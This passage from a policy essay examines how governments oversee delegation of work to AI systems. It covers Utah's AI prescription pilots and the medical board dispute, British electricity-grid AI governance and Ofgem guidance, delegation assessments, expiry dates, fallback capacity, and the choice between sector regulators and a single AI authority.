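Zach Boyd, director of Utah's AI office, told KSL that "we have a shortage of workers" in health care, along with long waits and high prices, but he did not mention doctors or dermatologists in particular. The statement of purpose in the acne pilot's contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), refers only to the state's programme for testing AI. The office makes the shortage argument more fully for Legion's pilot, noting that most Utah counties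 have an official shortage of mental health providers and that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to care.

At first, the acne pilot makes any shortage of doctors slightly worse, because two physicians approve a prescription that one could have written. It saves doctors time only once they stop checking every case, so both the company and the state have a reason to reach that stage quickly. An agreement lasts 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length, so a company that wants results to show for its pilot has a deadline, even though the office says pilots advance on evidence and not on a schedule.

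### Who can stop a pilot

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, led to a dispute over who should make renewal decisions. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the medicine still works. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter and asked the state to suspend the pilot.

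The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a physician was still approving every renewal, so patients were receiving the usual standard of care. It adds that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand and that the board's role is only advisory. The AI office and the licensing division both belong to the state's Department of Commerce. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Boyd said the department "draws and redraws those lines all the time" between professions.

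The protest seems to have had some effect. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals before the state approves them. The office has also tightened a rule for Doctronic. The company could originally move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, so the software might have gained control over a medicine it had hardly ever handled. Each group of medicines now requires its own 250 prescriptions.

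Evidence that the approach works is still thin. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in an update (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). It also reported no robust evidence of benefits, since it had planned to measure most of them later. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system could exploit. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs federal permission, which a state cannot waive.

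Utah may soon define human review much more strictly. A draft law that the AI office posted in November 2026 would require a clinician to evaluate every output before it reaches the patient, with the power to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) says that "meaningful review" would not include samples, checks after the fact, arrangements in which the output goes ahead unless someone stops it, or review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time.

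Under this definition, the later stages of the acne pilot involve no meaningful review. The draft would still allow them, but only under a temporary agreement with the state. Whoever controls such a system could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider. This regulates staged autonomy honestly because it prevents a company from presenting a monthly sample as though a doctor were checking each patient.

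But a legal definition cannot make reviewers independent. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. If juries think this way, a doctor takes a legal risk by overruling a machine, even where the law guarantees the right to do so.

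### Common rules for British electricity

A staged pilot tests one company's product, so it cannot show what will happen when many companies' software acts on the same grid. It also does not cover firms that never apply. Sector-wide rules can address both problems, and Britain is developing such rules for electricity.

The government asked its adviser Lucy Yu to review the subject. Her terms of reference, *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), mention "the prospect of autonomous grids" as well as improvements to existing methods. In her interim plan, Yu warned that decisions over the next few years would probably shape how the system works. Her full review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, came out in September 2026 with recommendations in four areas:

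- operating and planning the electricity system according to risk, with the help of AI
- making sure that consumers gain from flexible electricity use directed by AI
- establishing clear governance as systems become more autonomous
- deploying proven AI faster

Operating a grid according to risk would make the governance of autonomy more important. British engineers now mostly follow fixed security rules, such as keeping enough reserve power to survive the sudden loss of a large power station. Under a risk-based approach, they would also weigh how likely each failure is at the time. On a calm day, when storms are unlikely to bring down a line, they might safely send more power through existing lines. That could lower bills and reduce the need for new lines. But a fixed margin also protects against forecasting errors, whereas the safety of a margin calculated by software depends on the accuracy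 of the software's estimates. Somebody has to decide how much of the fixed margin to give up, and on what evidence.

Deploying proven AI faster is compatible with governing autonomy carefully if AI counts as proven only for a particular use. Software that predicts solar output is proven as a source of advice to engineers. If an operator connected the same forecasts to a program that switched power stations on and off automatically, an error that an engineer might have noticed would take effect immediately, so the operator would need new evidence. Clear governance would therefore have to specify who may authorise this change, what evidence they need first, and who can reverse it. Yu's recommendations are not binding, but the government could adopt them in the strategy it has promised.

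Ofgem, the energy regulator, has so far relied on voluntary guidance. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, updated in May 2026, sets out good practice that it "encourages" companies to adopt. In June, Ofgem asked the industry about assurance, including whether the available tools for testing, monitoring and explaining AI were mature enough. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors replied that energy companies have no shared understanding of what counts as good assurance, and some struggle even to keep track of the AI their staff use. Ofgem now proposes, in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, to add good practice guidance on assurance.

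Guidance of this kind costs little and can change quickly, but it may have the least influence on the companies that need it most. Energy UK (2025), a trade association, argued during an earlier consultation that failure to follow Ofgem's AI guidance should not by itself lead to enforcement. By contrast, Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking its licence conditions. Ofgem could use guidance to find out which checks work, then make the essential ones compulsory for control rooms and other critical systems. When Ofgem consulted on a 12-month "sandbox" for testing AI under supervision, respondents wanted stricter requirements for critical infrastructure, according to Ofgem's decision.

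Vague rules also cause problems. *AI in energy*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, argues that companies may abandon worthwhile investments if they cannot tell how Ofgem will judge them, particularly where the benefits go mainly to consumers. *A review of Ofgem*, a government summary of responses to a wider consultation, reports a common complaint that Ofgem's remit is unclear and leaves gaps.

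### Licences for controlling household devices

The UK government also plans to use powers in the Energy Act 2023 to license firms that remotely control electrical devices in homes and small businesses, such as car chargers and heat pumps. Ofgem would issue the licences and enforce conditions on consumer protection, security and grid stability. One firm's software may control enough small devices to affect the whole country, and licensing addresses this danger, which no single household or network operator can see.

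Britain's grid is meant to withstand the sudden loss of about 1,800 MW of generation. By a rough calculation, a fault that started 257,000 home chargers at once, at 7 kW each, would have a similar effect. A separate bill, introduced in November 2025, would put firms able to control at least 300 MW, or about 43,000 such chargers, under stricter cybersecurity rules. A medium-sized charging company could reach that threshold.

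These licences would apply whether a firm used AI or simple timers, which makes sense because either could start charging thousands of cars at midnight. They would also help fill the institutional gap, because an energy regulator would impose them on firms carrying out an energy policy, without waiting for a general AI law. The main disadvantage is that small firms may struggle with the paperwork, which would leave more devices under the control of a few large firms. The scheme is still a plan, so it is too early to judge its effects.

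### Assessing delegation when a government sets the goal

A licence or a staged pilot comes after somebody has decided to use a machine. To influence that decision, governments would have to consider delegation while they are still drawing up a labour or climate plan. Environmental law offers a model. Under an EU directive that has applied since 2004, public authorities must carry out a strategic environmental assessment of many plans for energy, transport, land use and other fields. Britain kept the system when it left the EU. It works as follows:

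1. The authority determines whether the plan is likely to have significant effects on the environment.
2. It consults environmental agencies about what to examine.
3. It writes a report on the likely effects of the plan and of reasonable alternatives.
4. It publishes the report with the draft plan, so that the public can comment on both.
5. It takes the report and the comments into account before adopting the plan, and explains why it chose this plan over the alternatives.
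6. It monitors what happens.

The authority can still choose a plan that harms the environment, but it has to do so openly, and courts can enforce the procedure. In 2012 the High Court in London sent back part of a development plan for the Norwich area because the councils had not properly explained and compared the alternatives to their preferred site.

No country appears to require a similar assessment of delegation. If one did, ministries might have to answer questions like these:

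| Question | A plan to staff care homes | A plan for clean electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions would pass to machines? | Whether a carer checks on a resident at night | When a car charges and which battery runs |
| What else could meet the goal? | Higher pay, more immigration, different services | More power lines, more storage, fixed rules, variable prices |
| Would less delegation be enough? | Sensors that add to night rounds instead of replacing them | Software that recommends while engineers decide |
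| Who could do the work without the machine? | Night staff whom the home still employs | Engineers who still practise |
| What would show that the plan was failing? | Missed alarms, falls, posts that stay empty | Near misses, frequent overrides, rising costs |

The question about alternatives is probably the most useful, because a ministry that rejected higher pay or immigration could no longer claim that a lack of people had left it no choice. Officials would also need to explain how they chose a numerical target, such as Japan's 10 million robots, and how many workers the robots were supposed to replace.

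Environmental assessments have well-known weaknesses that this version would share. Authorities sometimes choose an option before writing up the alternatives. The reports can be very long, and they take months to prepare and often require consultants. The directive also exempts budgets and plans that serve only civil emergencies or national defence. If a government copied those exemptions, subsidies for care robots, pandemic measures and autonomous weapons would all be exempt, although they are among the clearest cases of delegation adopted for other reasons.

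An assessment can identify which decisions would become too numerous for people, even if it cannot predict what will make them instead. The strongest practical objection to requiring one is that nobody can predict the technology. British officials who drew up the country's first legally binding climate targets in 2008, for example, could not have foreseen AI agents that trade electricity. But the ministry can revise the assessment when the technology changes. To limit the cost, a government could require assessments only for plans that include a target for machines, pay for them, or lower a service's minimum staffing.

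Canada has something similar for individual systems. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using software to make or support administrative decisions about people. Officials fill in a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. Their answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, from little to very high. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments have to publish the results of the assessment.

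The questionnaire also covers reasons for automation, such as a backlog of cases, and whether the department considered alternatives without it. The question about alternatives is the right one, but officials usually answer it after they have chosen a system, and they score their own project. Completing the form does little to relieve a staff shortage caused by a decision made three years earlier. The Canadian rules also do not apply to private companies or to the provinces, which run most health care. Their direct effect on decisions is hard to measure, though publication at least lets outsiders see why a department automated something.

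The two kinds of assessment would work best together, as they do in environmental law, where the government assesses an energy plan and a developer may still have to assess a particular power station that the plan allows. The first assessment would cover whether a service needs delegation, and the second whether a given system is fit for the purpose.

### Expiry dates

A permission that officials grant in a hurry can easily outlast the reason for it. An expiry date addresses this by ending the permission unless someone makes a case for keeping it. Lawmakers then have to approve its continuation, rather than supervise it and step in if they want it to end.

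Expiry dates are common in emergency law. Germany's automatic curfew law expired at the end of June 2021, and most of Britain's main coronavirus law expired after two years. The FDA's two pandemic policies on medical software also had expiry dates, and the agency ended one and kept the other. Utah's agreements lapse unless the state extends them.

However, lawmakers may renew a permission without much thought. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 of the act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date is more useful if officials must publish evidence before they can renew a permission, including how the service would manage without the machine. Expiry dates may also deter companies from investing in something they might have to withdraw in a year.

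Expiry dates on permission to use a machine work badly once a service depends on it. If a town's permission for driverless buses expired after the town had lost its last driver, the council would have to renew the permission or leave passengers without a bus. It could let the permission lapse without stopping the service only if it had kept another way to run the buses.

### Fallback capacity and public reporting

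A duty to maintain fallback capacity would require an organisation to stay able to run the essential parts of a service by hand, and to practise doing so. Practice matters because unused skills fade and a written plan may depend on staff who have left. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed a similar duty on banks and insurers since January 2025. They must have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions, and must test them. By the end of 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a national blackout, and all demand within five days. It pays power stations to be ready to restart without outside electricity.

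Both rules could cover AI agents with small changes, though neither was written with them in mind. The grid operator could schedule power stations without its new software for one shift a month and record how much worse the results were. A hospital could have its doctors read some scans unaided, which would keep them in practice and show whether they were losing their skills.

The US Naval Academy had no such duty when it stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, after satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill obsolete. The threat of cyberattacks led it to bring the subject back in 2015, which was possible because some people still knew how to teach it.

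Fallback capacity is expensive, especially where the reason for automating was a lack of workers. The town with driverless buses might not find even five drivers willing to stay on as a reserve. In Utah, every prescription goes back to physicians after a severe adverse event, which works only if there are enough physicians. Reviewing 1,000 prescriptions a week at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or the work of two full-time doctors. Neighbouring towns or hospitals could share a reserve, but it would have to be large enough for a fault that affects them all at once.

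For some services, the duty would not be worth the cost. Few people would be harmed if an app that recommends music stopped working for a week. The case for the duty is strongest where people cannot wait for the service and where the organisation could not quickly rebuild its old workforce.

Governments also need to know how many such services there are, since no single town or hospital can see how much its whole region depends on software. They could find out if organisations publicly reported how much they delegate. American federal agencies publish yearly lists of their uses of AI, and Britain requires central departments to publish records of important algorithms, although few appeared in the first months after publication became compulsory. These lists and records mainly show which systems exist. Oversight would benefit more from knowing how many decisions each system makes without approval,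 how many machines one person supervises, how often people overrule them, and how long it took to restore the service by hand at the last rehearsal.

Utah comes closer to this than most governments. Companies must report monthly how often their AI agreed with the physicians and how often it referred patients to a person. The office publishes the agreements that specify these measures. Companies elsewhere often object that such figures are trade secrets, as Waymo does with its ratio of staff to cars. A regulator could publish industry totals where a single company's figures would reveal too much.

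### Sector regulators or one AI authority

People who accept that some of these remedies are necessary still disagree about who should apply them. Sector regulators understand the work, so an energy regulator knows why an engineer might pass over the cheapest battery, and a medical board knows when a renewal that looks routine is not. They can also withdraw licences and send inspectors without a new law. Britain has generally taken this approach, leaving existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields.

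One argument for a single AI authority is that the same models and cloud providers serve many sectors. If hospitals, banks and grid operators all depended on one supplier, each regulator might find the risk in its own sector acceptable while nobody assessed the combined risk. Few people have the expertise to test advanced AI, and a dozen regulators would have to compete for them. Sector regulators may also share the goal that makes delegation tempting. Since 2023, Ofgem has had a legal duty to take Britain's net zero targets into account, which could make it harder for Ofgem to refuse software that seems likely to help meet them.

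But a central authority can have its own conflict of interest. Utah's AI office must both protect the public and foster innovation, and the main resistance to its prescription pilots came from the medical board. Separating promotion from approval may therefore matter more than whether there is one regulator or many. Sector regulators could decide whether a system may be used, while a central body with no responsibility for promoting AI could test the models, track shared suppliers and collect reports of failures. Countries already have a similar division in transport, where independent investigators examine accidents and regulators decide how to respond to their findings.

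### Precaution, learning by use and the cost of delay

Regulators also disagree about how much they need to know before they let people use a system. Supporters of precaution want a company to prove the system is safe first. Supporters of learning by use reply that some evidence appears only once a system is operating, and that rules written too early will address the wrong problems. Japan favours the second approach, which its government calls "responsible agile governance". Its 2025 AI law imposes no fines, and officials rely mainly on existing laws and guidelines they can revise as they see what happens.

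Delay can defeat the goal automation was meant to serve. If a better solar forecast saves £30 million a year in reserve power, as Open Climate Fix's has done in Britain, a two-year approval process would cost £60 million and cause some additional emissions. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 840 more crashes with injuries over the distance its cars have driven. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until they were certain the cars were safe, and people had driven those miles instead, many of those injuries would have happened. Caution also harms patients who cannot get an appointment, though regulators' statistics seldom include their suffering.

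These figures are easy to calculate once the system has turned out to work. A regulator deciding in advance has to consider that it might fail, and that a bad failure can also delay the goal. Cruise's crash in San Francisco led to the end of its robotaxi service, and England's exam model lasted four days. A company that moves too fast can make the public less willing to accept a better product later.

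The more harm a mistake could do, and the harder that harm would be to undo, the more evidence Utah's office requires before a trial. This is a reasonable way to choose between learning by use and precaution. It favors learning by use for acne creams and most car charging, where mistakes are small and people can correct them, and precaution for a grid's control room, where one mistake can affect millions of people at once.

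To account for labour shortages, the rule should also consider whether the delegation itself can be reversed. Harm to a patient or passenger may be easy to undo even when the delegation is not, as in the town that lost all its bus drivers. Agile governance depends on being able to change course, so its supporters have as much reason as anyone to want fallback capacity. If a council still employs some drivers, it can learn from a bad year with driverless buses, but if it has none, it must keep the buses running while the manufacturer looks for the fault.
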